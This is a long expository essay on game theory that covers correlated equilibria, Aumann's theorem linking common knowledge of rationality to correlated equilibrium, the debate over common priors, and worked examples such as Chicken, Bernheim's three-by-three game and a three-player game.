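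The theorem excludes trivial games, as *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* (2010) notes. If nobody's action ever affected their own payoff, for example, every joint distribution would be a correlated equilibrium, and some independent ones would lie in the interior of the polytope. In other games, if the polytope is full-dimensional, as it is for Chicken, the distributions in its interior give every player a strict reason to follow every recommendation. A mixed Nash equilibrium never does, because a player who randomizes is indifferent between the actions they might be told to play.

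If a planner wants to choose a device that maximises an average over outcomes, such as expected total payoff or the chance of avoiding a crash, some corner will always be at least as good as every other point. Evangelista and Raghavan (1996) grouped the Nash equilibria of two-player games into maximal sets within which the players' strategies are interchangeable, and showed that every corner of such a set is also a corner of the correlated equilibrium polytope. In Chicken each Nash equilibrium forms a set of its own, so all three are corners of the polytope.

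A planner could therefore prefer the mixed equilibrium of Chicken to every other correlated equilibrium, but only with a rather odd goal. For example, the planner might want the drivers to choose the same action as often as possible, counting a crash the same as a double swerve. The drivers choose the same action 5/9 of the time in the mixed equilibrium and half the time under the best symmetric device.

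The result for two players doesn't carry over to payoffs. The mixed equilibrium is a corner of the set of distributions, but it gives each driver 4.67, between the worst device's 3.6 and the best device's 5.25. Its pair of payoffs is therefore inside the set of payoff pairs that correlated equilibria can produce. Evangelista and Raghavan give a more extreme example, a game in which no Nash equilibrium has payoffs at a corner of that set. *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria* shows that the polytope of a two-player game can also have many more corners than the game has Nash equilibria of the relevant kind.

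With more players, mixed equilibria stop being corners. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) explains this with a counting argument. If *n* players have two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations of actions and 2ⁿ probabilities to determine. At a corner, at least 2ⁿ of the constraints must hold with equality. Only 2n of these can be obedience conditions, one for each action of each player, and one more is the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The rest must set individual probabilities to zero, so a corner can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations.

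If all *n* players mix in a Nash equilibrium, all 2ⁿ combinations of actions have positive probability. With two players, the equilibrium could be a corner of the set of correlated equilibria, since it uses 4 combinations and a corner can use up to 5. With three players it can't be, because it uses 8 and a corner can use at most 7. With ten players it uses 1,024, and the limit is 21.

A simple example is three people playing Matching Pennies in a ring. Each puts down one penny and plays it against both neighbours, trying to match one and differ from the other. Tossing fair coins is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a mediator draws the three recommendations at random from the combinations with an even number of heads. Whatever a player is told, each neighbour, taken separately, is still equally likely to show heads or tails. The payoffs depend only on these separate comparisons, so everyone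 remains willing to obey. The same is true if the mediator uses only the combinations with an odd number of heads. The Nash equilibrium is the average of these two other correlated equilibria, so it cannot be a corner of the set of correlated equilibria.

Rudov and colleagues extend the result to players with any finite numbers of actions. In generic games (all but a negligible set of special cases), a Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. If three or more do, any planner with a goal that exactly one correlated equilibrium serves best can do strictly better than the Nash equilibrium. In particular, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff, though it may not benefit everyone. Rudov and colleagues find that improving every player's payoff at once requires more players to be randomising, although the number needed grows only logarithmically with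 the size of the group.

These results assume that somebody can send correlated signals. Three strangers with no mediator and nothing to observe in common can't use any of the better devices, so none of them has a reason to play differently just because their mixed equilibrium could be improved.

### Permitted and required

The argument from public advice shows that if there is a known theory of rational play, its recommendations must form a correlated equilibrium. This rules out telling both drivers to swerve. But the argument doesn't show that rational players should follow a recommendation just because it meets this condition. Chicken has infinitely many correlated equilibria, and the drivers can't play them all. Each is permissible as advice, but it would take a further reason to make one of them required. Aumann's theorem about rational players, which also leads to correlated equilibrium,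 has the same limitation in games like this one.

Two further premises would together single out the mixed equilibrium. If the drivers have no mediator and no shared signals, they have to act independently, and only the three Nash equilibria are left. If the theory must also give the same advice to drivers in identical positions, only the mixed equilibrium is left. Symmetry alone rules out much less, because the symmetric correlated equilibria still form a four-sided region whose corners are the public coin toss, the mixed equilibrium, and the best and worst devices. One could also require the theory to recommend the symmetric device that is best for the drivers. They would agree on which one that is, since every symmetric device gives them equal payoffs, but it would be the device that gives each of them 5.25, not the mixed equilibrium.

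Game theorists have often accepted that being a Nash equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for a solution to be rational. Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, describes it as a basic tenet that a rational solution, if one exists, must be a Nash equilibrium, and as the consensus view that some Nash equilibria are not rational solutions. Giocoli cites Ken Binmore, who calls the standard justification "negative". It explains why an authoritative book on game theory could not recommend anything else, but it doesn't give a player a positive reason to choose one action over another. Giocoli also reports David Kreps's view that only a Nash equilibrium can be a self-enforcing agreement, but that this doesn't explain how the players come to agree or what they should do if they don't.

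The philosopher Mathias Risse took a harsher view in 2000, concluding that the usual arguments for playing a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game, including the appeals to self-enforcing agreements and to correlated equilibrium, all fail or have a very limited scope. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, quotes one of his objections, which is about players who can follow each other's reasoning completely. A Nash equilibrium only guarantees that nobody gains by deviating alone, so two players may still both profit by deviating together. If the first would find it reasonable to deviate when the second does too, and the second works this out, the second will deviate, knowing that the first will do the same.

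This is persuasive in the stag hunt when both hunters are about to settle for hare. Hunters who understood each other this well could reason that they should both hunt the stag, and neither would then want to switch back to hare.

In Chicken, Risse's objection needs a further assumption. Both drivers would prefer that both swerve for certain, which pays 6 each, to the mixed equilibrium. But a driver who foresees that the other will swerve does better by going straight, so the joint deviation is unstable unless each driver's choice depends on the other's. Whether players may reason as if it does is a separate and much more controversial question. Without that assumption, the objection shows that transparent players may abandon one equilibrium for another, but not that they have reason to settle on a pair of actions that isn't an equilibrium. The objection is still a serious problem for anyone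 who thinks passing the test is enough to make advice good.

### Who or what chooses the equilibrium

Nash's first principle was that a rational prediction should be unique, and van Damme recognises that games with many equilibria threaten the whole argument. A theory can't guide the players' expectations unless it specifies which equilibrium to expect. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to solve this in 1988 with a general theory of equilibrium selection. Van Damme finds that the properties one might want from self-enforcing advice can easily conflict, and he expects the search for a universal solution to continue. The problem is old, and *Rationality and Indeterminacy* interprets both the many proposed refinements of Nash equilibrium and the search for better versions of rationality as responses to it.

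In 1960 Thomas Schelling argued that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium, including something outside the payoffs, can lead them to play it, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Myerson takes this to mean that culture and history can be decisive even when everybody is perfectly rational. He compares this with mixed equilibria, where each player's behaviour may depend on something trivial that only that player knows. When a game has several equilibria, behaviour may depend on something trivial that all the players know. Aumann's device for Chicken combines the two, because each recommendation is private but also gives the player who receives it some information about the other player's recommendation.

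Players can also get such signals without a mediator. In a comment on Nisan's *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* (2020), a LessWrong post, the user abramdemski points out that people could use many things in their environment to coordinate, such as the weather. abramdemski also criticises Nash equilibrium for assuming that players are certain which equilibrium they are in while they are still working out how to play.

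The economist Herbert Gintis thought that social norms mostly determine which equilibrium people play. His *Social norms as choreography* (2010) compares a norm to a choreographer who gives everyone their steps. One of his examples has the same structure as the concert game, but the players are a man and a woman. If both believe in a norm that the man decides, each expects the other to go to the man's favourite, so both go there, whether or not the norm is fair.

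The Hawk–Dove game has the same structure as Chicken. Two animals or people contest a territory worth *v*. A hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats, a dove backs down if its opponent escalates, and two doves get *v*/2 each on average. If the loss from injury, *w*, is greater than *v*, the only equilibrium that treats both alike is for each to play hawk with probability *v*/*w*. When *w* is only slightly greater than *v*, fighting uses up almost all the territory's value. Gintis adds a property norm under which whoever arrived first plays hawk and the latecomer plays dove. Nobody fights, and someone who is equally likely to arrive first or second gets *v*/2 on average.

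The same norm would work less well for Aumann's drivers. If the driver who arrives first goes straight and the other swerves, the result is the same as with the public coin toss, an average of 4.5 each, which is slightly less than in the mixed equilibrium. Two doves get *v* between them, the same total as a hawk and a dove, so always making one player the hawk loses nothing. But two drivers who swerve get 12 between them, compared with 9 when only one swerves, so a norm that never lets both swerve gives up the extra 3. To do as well as Aumann's device, a norm would need signals that leave each driver partly uncertain about what the other will do.

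Gintis's main example is traffic lights. He argues that they can't be selecting a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because that game has no lights. This seems to overstate the contrast. A driver who sees "go" can infer that the crossing traffic sees "stop", so obeying the lights is optimal only if going is a best reply to stopping and stopping is a best reply to going. That makes each phase of the lights a Nash equilibrium of the game at the crossing. The lights add a public way to alternate between these equilibria. Gintis is right that a norm can do more than this, but his examples of traffic lights and a property rule don't require more.

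According to Gintis, norms work only if the players start from a common prior, which he thinks a shared culture can provide. People who disagree fundamentally about how their society works won't follow the same choreography. Players also need a reason to comply when a recommendation leaves them indifferent, and Gintis suggests that people have a disposition to follow norms. Even a very weak disposition is enough to break a tie, and a stronger one can outweigh private motives that the norm doesn't take into account. For example, police officers who have absorbed a strong enough culture of honesty may report a crime despite the offer of a bribe.

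In Chicken, such a disposition matters when a player gains little or nothing by obeying. Suppose one driver is late for work and secretly values going straight at 0.3 more than the payoff in the table. Under Aumann's device, this driver still swerves when told to, because obeying is better by 0.5 at the table's payoffs. Under the best symmetric device, obeying is no better than disobeying at those payoffs, so the driver disobeys unless respecting the norm is worth at least 0.3 to them. Strictly speaking, though, a driver who respects the norm is playing a different game, because obedience has a payoff of its own.

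For most drivers, a norm matters mainly as evidence about what other drivers will do, so they have good reason to follow it only where it is in force. Someone who moves from a country where people drive on the right to one where they drive on the left should change sides, even though the payoffs are the same in both countries.

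## A three-by-three game: what shared knowledge of rationality implies

Players who have neither a mediator nor a norm to guide them can still reason about each other. Each may know that the other is rational, know that the other knows this, and so on without end, which makes their rationality common knowledge. In 1984 the economist Douglas Bernheim published a game in which this knowledge rules nothing out, although the game has only one equilibrium. Nau and McCardle use it as an example. Rose chooses the row and Colin chooses the column:

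| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Rose's best reply is bottom if Colin plays left, middle if he plays centre, and top if he plays right. Colin's best reply is left if Rose plays top, centre if she plays middle, and right if she plays bottom. Middle and centre are therefore the only pair of definite actions that are best replies to each other. Each player gets 3 from that pair, a total of 6, while the two payoffs in each of the other cells add up to 7.

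### A reason for every action

Suppose Rose plays top because she expects Colin to play right. Colin would play right if he expected her to play bottom. She would play bottom if she expected him to play left, and he would play left if he expected her to play top. Rose can repeat these four steps forever without supposing that either player is irrational or thinks the other is. The same cycle justifies bottom, left and right, while middle and centre justify each other.

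Bernheim and David Pearce independently turned this kind of reasoning into a theory in 1984. Their procedure first removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief about what the other players will do. It then removes every action that is not a best reply to any belief in which the other players use only the remaining actions, and repeats this step until there are no more actions to remove. The actions that remain are called rationalizable. In Bernheim's game the first round removes nothing, so all six actions are rationalizable and all nine cells are possible.

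In another of Nau and McCardle's examples, the procedure settles everything:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Bottom gives Rose a lower payoff than top whatever Colin does, so we eliminate it first. Right is a best reply only if Colin thinks bottom is likely enough, so we eliminate right next. This second step also requires Colin to know that Rose is rational.

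In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang (1988) worked out how much knowledge each round requires. A rational player chooses an action that survives the first round. A rational player who knows that the others are rational chooses one that survives two rounds, and each further layer of knowledge adds another round. With common knowledge of rationality, the action must survive every round. They also proved that common knowledge of rationality implies nothing more, because any action that survives every round is a best choice under some beliefs consistent with that common knowledge.

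Bernheim and Pearce also required each player to treat the others' actions as independent of one another. Tan and Werlang's result holds without this requirement, which makes no difference in a two-player game.

The outer actions are still odd. If Rose plays top because she is sure Colin will play right, and Colin does play right because he is sure she will play bottom, then she is correct and he is wrong. With beliefs like these, exactly one player is wrong in every corner of the table. Nau and McCardle describe the outer actions as ones that people can justify only by believing they can outguess each other.

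### Aumann's theorem

Aumann wanted to know what rational players would do if they did not know one another's actions. His model has a finite set of states of the world, each of which describes everything the players might be uncertain about, including what each of them does.

Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into groups called cells. The player learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within it apart. For example, suppose only the four corner outcomes of Bernheim's game can occur, and call them TL, TR, BL and BR. If Rose and Colin each know only their own action, Rose's cells are {TL, TR} and {BL, BR}, and Colin's are {TL, BL} and {TR, BR}.

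Each player also has a prior, a probability distribution over the states before they learn anything, and updates it on learning which cell they are in. A common prior means that everyone starts from the same distribution. They may end up with different probabilities, because they learn different things. Each player must take the same action in every state within any one of their cells, since players know their own actions.

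The theorem is as follows. *If the players have a common prior, and at every state each player's action maximises expected payoff given that player's information, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.*

To prove it, take any player *i*, any action *a* and any alternative *b*. Let s(ω) be what the other players do in state ω, and let p(ω) be the prior probability of that state.

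Consider one cell in which player *i* chooses *a*. Because the choice is rational, the expected payoff from *a* given that cell is at least the expected payoff from *b*. Multiplying both by the probability of the cell gives

Σ p(ω) × [u(a, s(ω)) − u(b, s(ω))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states in the cell. Player *i* may choose *a* in several cells. Adding up their inequalities gives one inequality of the same form, whose sum runs over every state in which player *i* chooses *a*.

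Now group those states by what the other players do. Let p(a, s) be the total probability of the states in which player *i* chooses *a* and the others choose *s*. The inequality becomes

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

which is the obedience condition. The argument works for every player and every pair of actions. The common prior ensures that the same joint distribution appears in all the players' conditions, so that distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

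Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2005) show in *Proof of Proposition 3.11* that rationality at every state is enough for a correlated equilibrium in which each player may use different probabilities. If the players also have a common prior, they use the same probabilities, and the equilibrium is called "objective".

The theorem requires the players to be rational in every state, which amounts to common knowledge of rationality. If they are rational in every state, no player thinks it possible that someone is irrational, or that another player thinks this possible, and so on. Conversely, if their rationality is common knowledge, we can discard every state except those the players consider possible, those they think others might consider possible, and so on. The players are rational in all the states that remain.

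The converse of the theorem also holds. For any correlated equilibrium, let the states be the combinations of actions that the mediator might draw, and let each player know only their own recommendation. The obedience conditions then ensure that every player chooses rationally at every state. Correlated equilibria are therefore exactly the patterns of play that are possible when players share a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge.

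To apply this to Bernheim's game, we need its correlated equilibria. Compare each outer action with the middle one. Writing M for Rose's middle row and C for Colin's centre column, the obedience conditions are:

- Rose, top: 2 × p(TR) − 5 × p(TL) − p(TC) ≥ 0
- Rose, bottom: 2 × p(BL) − 5 × p(BR) − p(BC) ≥ 0
- Colin, left: 2 × p(TL) − 5 × p(BL) − p(ML) ≥ 0
- Colin, right: 2 × p(BR) − 5 × p(TR) − p(MR) ≥ 0

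Adding the four lines gives

−3 × [p(TL) + p(TR) + p(BL) + p(BR)] − [p(TC) + p(BC) + p(ML) + p(MR)] ≥ 0.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so all eight in this expression must be zero. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for Rose to play middle and Colin to play centre with certainty. Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, this is also the only Nash equilibrium.

So if the players have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, they will play the middle pair. Each player can deduce with certainty what the other will do, whereas the usual defence of Nash equilibrium relies on the assumption that players have this certainty.

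### What the theorem does for Nash equilibrium

Aumann was answering critics who thought equilibrium conflicted with Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational person assigns probabilities to everything uncertain and maximises expected payoff. On that view, players should assign probabilities to one another's actions and choose accordingly, whether or not the result is an equilibrium. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey concluded in 1982 that Bayesian theory offered no way to determine those probabilities, and that game theorists should look to psychology. Aumann replied that they had ignored that rational players must consider how others reason about them. He called equilibrium "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view, provided that "equilibrium" means correlated equilibrium.

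This is the main reason to think that correlated equilibrium bears on how rational agents should play. The argument about public advice in Chicken assumed that all the players knew a theory of rational play. Aumann's argument doesn't require an adviser. The players can get their information from anywhere and only have to choose well given what they believe.

Because every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, some of this support extends to Nash equilibrium. By the converse of the theorem, players with a common prior and common knowledge of their rationality could be playing any Nash equilibrium. This includes mixed equilibria, which Aumann takes to describe the players' uncertainty about each other, so nobody has to randomise.

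As with public advice, this allows Nash equilibrium but does not require it when a game has other correlated equilibria. Singling out Nash equilibrium needs further assumptions about what the players know of each other's beliefs.

Each state specifies what Rose does, even though she is supposed to be free to choose. Aumann explains that the model takes the viewpoint of an outside observer, who doesn't know what she will choose. Colin doesn't know either, and the states have to represent his uncertainty. Whether Rose may treat her own choice as evidence about Colin's is a separate question.

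Frahm (2018) raises a different objection, about how much the players know about the model. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* argues that Aumann has players act as if they knew one another's strategies, the rules that link each player's information to an action. Aumann says that players do not in general know how the others are playing. Both claims can be true if Colin knows Rose's rule but not the information she applies it to, although that is still a lot for him to know.

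Aumann thinks such knowledge is built into the description of the states. If Colin were unsure how Rose's information was divided into cells, the states would be incomplete, and we could split them until they covered that uncertainty. He compares the list of states to a dictionary, from which nobody learns anything about the world. By the same reasoning, each player's prior is common knowledge. But this doesn't imply that the priors are equal, and Aumann acknowledges that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't follow from the Bayesian approach.

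### What is left without a common prior

Bernheim's game shows how much depends on that assumption. Return to the four corner states, and suppose Rose and Colin begin with these probabilities:

| State | Rose's prior | Colin's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Top, right | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Bottom, left | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Bottom, right | 1/8 | 3/8 |

When Rose plays top, she thinks Colin is playing right with probability ¾, so top gives her an expected payoff of ¾ × 7 = 5.25, while middle would give her 5. When Colin plays left, he thinks Rose is playing top with probability ¾, so left gives him an expected 5.25, while centre would give him 5. The same reasoning applies to the other two actions. Both players are rational in every state and this is common knowledge, yet they never play the game's only equilibrium. Each expects 5.25, although the payoffs in every corner add up to 7.

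Aumann calls a pattern like this a subjective correlated equilibrium. Every player meets the obedience conditions, but each uses their own probabilities. His example is a zero-sum game, in which Colin loses whatever Rose wins. The table gives her winnings:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Playing top guarantees Rose at least 1, and playing left guarantees that Colin loses no more than 1. Aumann finds the argument for playing these actions extremely compelling, and together they form the only correlated equilibrium.

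Now suppose that Rose always plays middle or bottom and Colin always plays centre or right. Whichever of her two actions she chooses, Rose thinks there is a ⅔ chance that they will land on a 9. Colin likewise thinks there is a ⅔ chance of a −9, whichever of his two he chooses. Rose therefore expects to win ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 9 = 3, and so does Colin, which is better than the 2 she would get from top or the 2 he would get from left. Both are choosing rationally given their own beliefs, and both expect to win 3 in a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

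Aumann reports that subjective correlated equilibrium rules out very little in general. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Any two-player game without such actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players give every outcome positive probability. It also has one in which each player expects almost their highest payoff in the table.

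Nau and McCardle report that Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved in 1987 that the rationalizable actions, with correlated beliefs allowed, are exactly those that occur in subjective correlated equilibria where each action is still optimal once the player has received their information. Without a common prior, Aumann's theorem therefore implies only that players choose rationalizable actions, and in Bernheim's game every action is rationalizable.

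### Should rational people share a prior?

Aumann's main defence of the common prior comes from John Harsanyi. In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), Aumann describes Harsanyi's view that people's subjective probabilities should differ only when their information differs. On this view, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

In 1987 Aumann added that probabilities, unlike utilities, can be biased. Economists let people have different utilities because utilities express tastes. We criticise people for wishful thinking, though, and we ask experts how likely something is but not what we should enjoy. He also pointed out that economists nearly always assume a common prior, often without saying so, and that the assumption lets them study the effects of information separately from other causes of disagreement.

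Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, starts from the same contrast, asking why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports Morris's conclusion that most justifications for the common prior assumption are pragmatic. One is that theorists could explain anything if they could choose different priors for different people. Hédoin replies that economists already allow people's preferences to differ, which is no less ad hoc.

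*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, following Morris, emphasises that some outcomes remain impossible even without a common prior. In the two-by-two game above, for example, common knowledge of rationality still leads to top and left, whatever the players' priors.

Morris thinks that the best argument against the common prior may be that it would prevent people from openly disagreeing. Rose and Colin openly disagree in all four states. Rose thinks there is a ¾ chance that the outcome is top-right or bottom-left, and Colin thinks there is a ¼ chance. Each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. He remarked then that this result might count as evidence against assuming a common prior, since sensible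 people do seem to disagree in this way.

Faruk Gul questioned whether the assumption has a clear meaning. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), he considers two interpretations. The prior might describe what the players believed before they received their information. In that case nothing in Bayesian theory requires them to have agreed, and it is odd to suppose that they had probabilities for their own future choices. Alternatively, there may have been no such earlier time, and the prior may only be a convenient way to write down what the players believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Gul argues that the prior stage then means nothing, so neither the assumption nor the conclusion of Aumann's theorem can be interpreted.

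According to Hédoin, Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage, at which Rose and Colin have no private information, can be hypothetical. If people with the same information have the same probabilities, Rose and Colin have equal probabilities at that stage. If each then receives private information and updates by Bayes' rule, their present beliefs come from one common prior, even if the earlier stage never happened. Hédoin finds this circular, because requiring people with the same information to have the same probabilities just restates the common prior assumption, so the argument will not persuade anyone who doubted it.

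A better answer to the charge that the assumption is meaningless is to restate it as a condition on what people believe now, as Bonanno and Nehring (1996) do in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. Another restatement uses bets. With finitely many states, the players lack a common prior exactly when they could make a bet among themselves from which everyone would expect to gain in every state. For example, if Rose bets Colin 1 at even odds that the outcome is top-right or bottom-left, each expects to gain ½, whatever they have learned. The common prior thus has consequences for present behaviour, and nobody needs to imagine an earlier stage. This explains what the assumption means, but it doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it.

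*Why Common Priors* (Hanson, 2001) gives a reason they might. Suppose Rose and Colin each believe that the process that gave them their priors, such as genes or upbringing, was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. Hanson proves that their priors must be the same. People with different priors must therefore disagree about where those priors came from. This gives Rose some reason to explain why her prior should be more reliable than Colin's. She could still deny that the process was equally likely to have swapped their priors.

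Two people might reasonably agree on the probabilities for a lottery or a natural event that happens often. Hédoin argues that games are harder because the right probability for Colin's action depends on Colin's own beliefs. Even if some method of choosing priors is supposed to be uniquely rational, Rose has reason to use it to predict Colin only if she thinks he uses it too. So no method can be rational for predicting other people regardless of what they believe.

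As an alternative, Hédoin suggests symmetric reasoning, an idea he takes from the philosopher David Lewis's work on conventions. People reason symmetrically if they draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and believe the others do too. For example, drivers approaching a red light all take it to mean that the crossing traffic will not stop. Hédoin shows that a model with a common prior can represent players who reason this way about a game. He regards this as a strong assumption that needs empirical support, and thinks that belonging to the same community may explain why it sometimes holds. Tan and Werlang likewise expect correlated equilibrium to be more plausible when players have discussed the game and agreed on a device beforehand.

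These arguments make a common prior reasonable for people with a shared background, but rationality does not require one. Aumann's theorem is therefore weaker advice for two strangers playing Bernheim's game than it first appears. Rose can rationally ignore it and play top if she has her own reasons to expect her opponent to play right.

### Betting against the group

Nau and McCardle reach a similar conclusion without assuming any prior. They follow Bruno de Finetti's theory of probability, in which a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. De Finetti proved that a person's bets avoid a certain loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every bet an expected value of at least zero. So people who avoid a certain loss behave as if they had assigned probabilities, even if they have never thought of any.

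The outside observer from the proof that correlated equilibria exist now offers Rose and Colin bets. If Rose plays top, her bet pays her top's payoff minus middle's, which is −5 if Colin plays left, −1 if he plays centre and 2 if he plays right. The observer arranges similar bets for bottom, left and right, but none for middle or centre. The observer puts the stakes in sealed envelopes, and a player opens an envelope only after choosing the action written on it.

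The players' gains from the bets, with Rose's first, are:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −5, 2 | −1, 0 | 2, −5 |
| **Middle** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, −5 | −1, 0 | −5, 2 |

If both players avoid the middle action, one wins 2 and the other loses 5, so the observer wins 3. If only one player avoids it, that player loses 1 to the observer. If Rose plays middle and Colin plays centre, no money changes hands. The observer can never lose, and the players can avoid losing as a group only by playing the equilibrium. Nau and McCardle also include bets that exchange top for bottom and left for right, but in this game those cancel out.

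The numbers 3 and 1 also appeared when we added up the four obedience conditions, because each condition is about the expected value of one of these bets. In a correlated equilibrium, every player's bets have an expected value of at least zero, so the players' expected total is also at least zero. If an outcome has positive probability in that equilibrium, the observer cannot win at that outcome without risking a loss at another. This proves half of Nau and McCardle's theorem. The other half uses a standard result about linear inequalities, which implies that if the observer has no safe way to win at an outcome, some correlated equilibrium gives that outcome positive probability.

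Their argument uses three increasingly strict standards. If each player only avoids a sure loss, they choose an action that is a best reply to some belief. If it is common knowledge that everyone does this, they choose rationalizable actions. If they also avoid every outcome at which the observer can safely win from the group, they choose outcomes that can occur in a correlated equilibrium. Nau and McCardle say that this last standard replaces the assumption of a common prior, which they derive as a theorem.

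This route has some advantages over Aumann's. The players don't need exact probabilities, and they don't have to know which correlated equilibrium they are playing. Adding Rose's losses to Colin's doesn't require comparing their utilities, because if either player's payoffs are measured in different units, the observer can adjust the stakes and the same outcomes remain safe from her.

The argument still makes substantial assumptions. The players' payoffs must be common knowledge, and they must value money linearly, so that winning 2 is exactly twice as good as winning 1. They must also accept together any bets they would accept separately. Many people would turn down large bets even at favourable odds, although this matters less if the stakes are small.

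The standard also applies to single outcomes, which limits what it can rule out. In Chicken, even a crash meets the standard, because the worst symmetric device recommends a crash with probability 1/5. All four outcomes of Matching Pennies also meet it. In games like these, no outcome gives the observer a riskless win, so one round of play can never violate the standard.

The most doubtful assumption is that players should care about losses to the group. Suppose Rose plays top because she expects Colin to play right. If he does, she wins 2 from her bet, as she expected. His loss of 5 gives the observer a profit, but it doesn't give Rose a reason to think she chose badly. Similarly, two people who disagree about a horse race aren't irrational just because they bet on different horses with the same bookmaker, who can make a certain profit from the pair.

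Nau and McCardle reply that the players can foresee this. A single set of stakes produces a joint loss at every outcome that fails the standard, so Rose and Colin can expect to lose money between them if they end up at one. They also know that each is betting on outguessing the other. But each could accept all this and still believe that the other will lose the money. Anyone who thinks that rational people can have different priors will think that Rose and Colin can rationally take these bets. Denying that they can relies on much the same judgement that supports the common prior.

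## A three-player game: when beliefs amount to a Nash equilibrium

Players who share a prior and know that the others are rational may still play a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In a three-player game of Aumann's, one such equilibrium yields twice the highest payoff that any player could get in a Nash equilibrium. Rose chooses top or bottom, Colin chooses left or right, and Matt chooses one of three payoff matrices, shown as the columns of this table. Each cell gives the payoffs to Rose, Colin and Matt, in that order.

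| Rose and Colin | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top, left** | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Top, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Bottom, left** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Bottom, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3 |

Suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends top and left on heads, and bottom and right on tails. Matt always hears "middle". If Rose hears "top", she knows that Colin has heard "left", so she gets 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. Colin is in the same position. Matt thinks each matching pair has probability ½, so he expects 2 from middle and ½ × 3 = 1.5 from either west or east. All three do best to obey, and each gets 2.

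No Nash equilibrium gives anybody more than 1. Suppose Matt picks middle for certain. If Rose and Colin settle on top and left, Matt can predict this and will switch to west, which gives him 3. If they settle on bottom and right, he will switch to east. The only other way for Rose and Colin to play best replies to each other is to toss separate fair coins. Matt then still prefers middle, which gives him 1 compared with 0.75 from west or east, but Rose and Colin fail to match half the time, so everyone's expected payoff is 1. To get 2 each, Rose and Colin must be sure of matching while Matt remains unsure which match it will be, and independent strategies cannot achieve both.

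Matt is willing to play middle whether the two coins are separate or shared. Nau and McCardle change the payoffs so that this is no longer true. In their version, Matt also gets 1 from west or east when the others don't match. If he avoids middle, Rose gets 1 for playing bottom and nothing for top, and Colin gets 1 for playing left and nothing for right. Matt then does at least as well with middle as with west only if "bottom, right" has probability at least ⅓, and at least as well as with east only if "top, left" has probability at least ⅓.

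Independent play can never meet both conditions. If Rose plays top with probability *x* and Colin plays left with probability *y*, the product of the two matching pairs' probabilities is *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/16, but two probabilities of at least ⅓ have a product of at least 1/9. Matt will therefore avoid middle if he thinks the others are choosing independently, and everyone gets 1. Nau and McCardle think that players who could communicate would hardly miss the better solution. Matt could announce that he will play middle and leave the other two to agree on a matching pair.

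### Mixtures as other people's uncertainty

Rose and Colin could choose their pair for any reason, without tossing a coin, as long as Matt could not guess the pair. Mixed strategies in general can be understood the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a long-running dispute about whether players really randomise or the probabilities represent something else, such as their opponents' uncertainty.

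Aumann takes mixed strategies to represent uncertainty. He finds it hard to believe that serious people base important decisions on a coin toss. In equilibrium, a player also gains nothing by randomising and does so only to keep the others from deviating. John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small variations in payoffs, known only to the player they affect, could make each player's behaviour look random to the others even though everyone had a single best action. Aumann's interpretation doesn't need these variations. In Matching Pennies, Rose may have decided on heads hours ago. The probability of ½ describes the belief of Colin, who doesn't know what she decided, and Rose knows he believes this.

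A player's probabilities for what the others will do are called a conjecture. On this reading, a mixed Nash equilibrium is a rather special pattern of conjectures, as Aumann illustrates with this joint distribution:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Bottom** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If Rose plays top, she thinks Colin is equally likely to play left or right. If she plays bottom, she thinks he plays left with probability 0.3/0.4 = ¾. Colin doesn't know which action she has chosen, so he cannot know what she believes about him.

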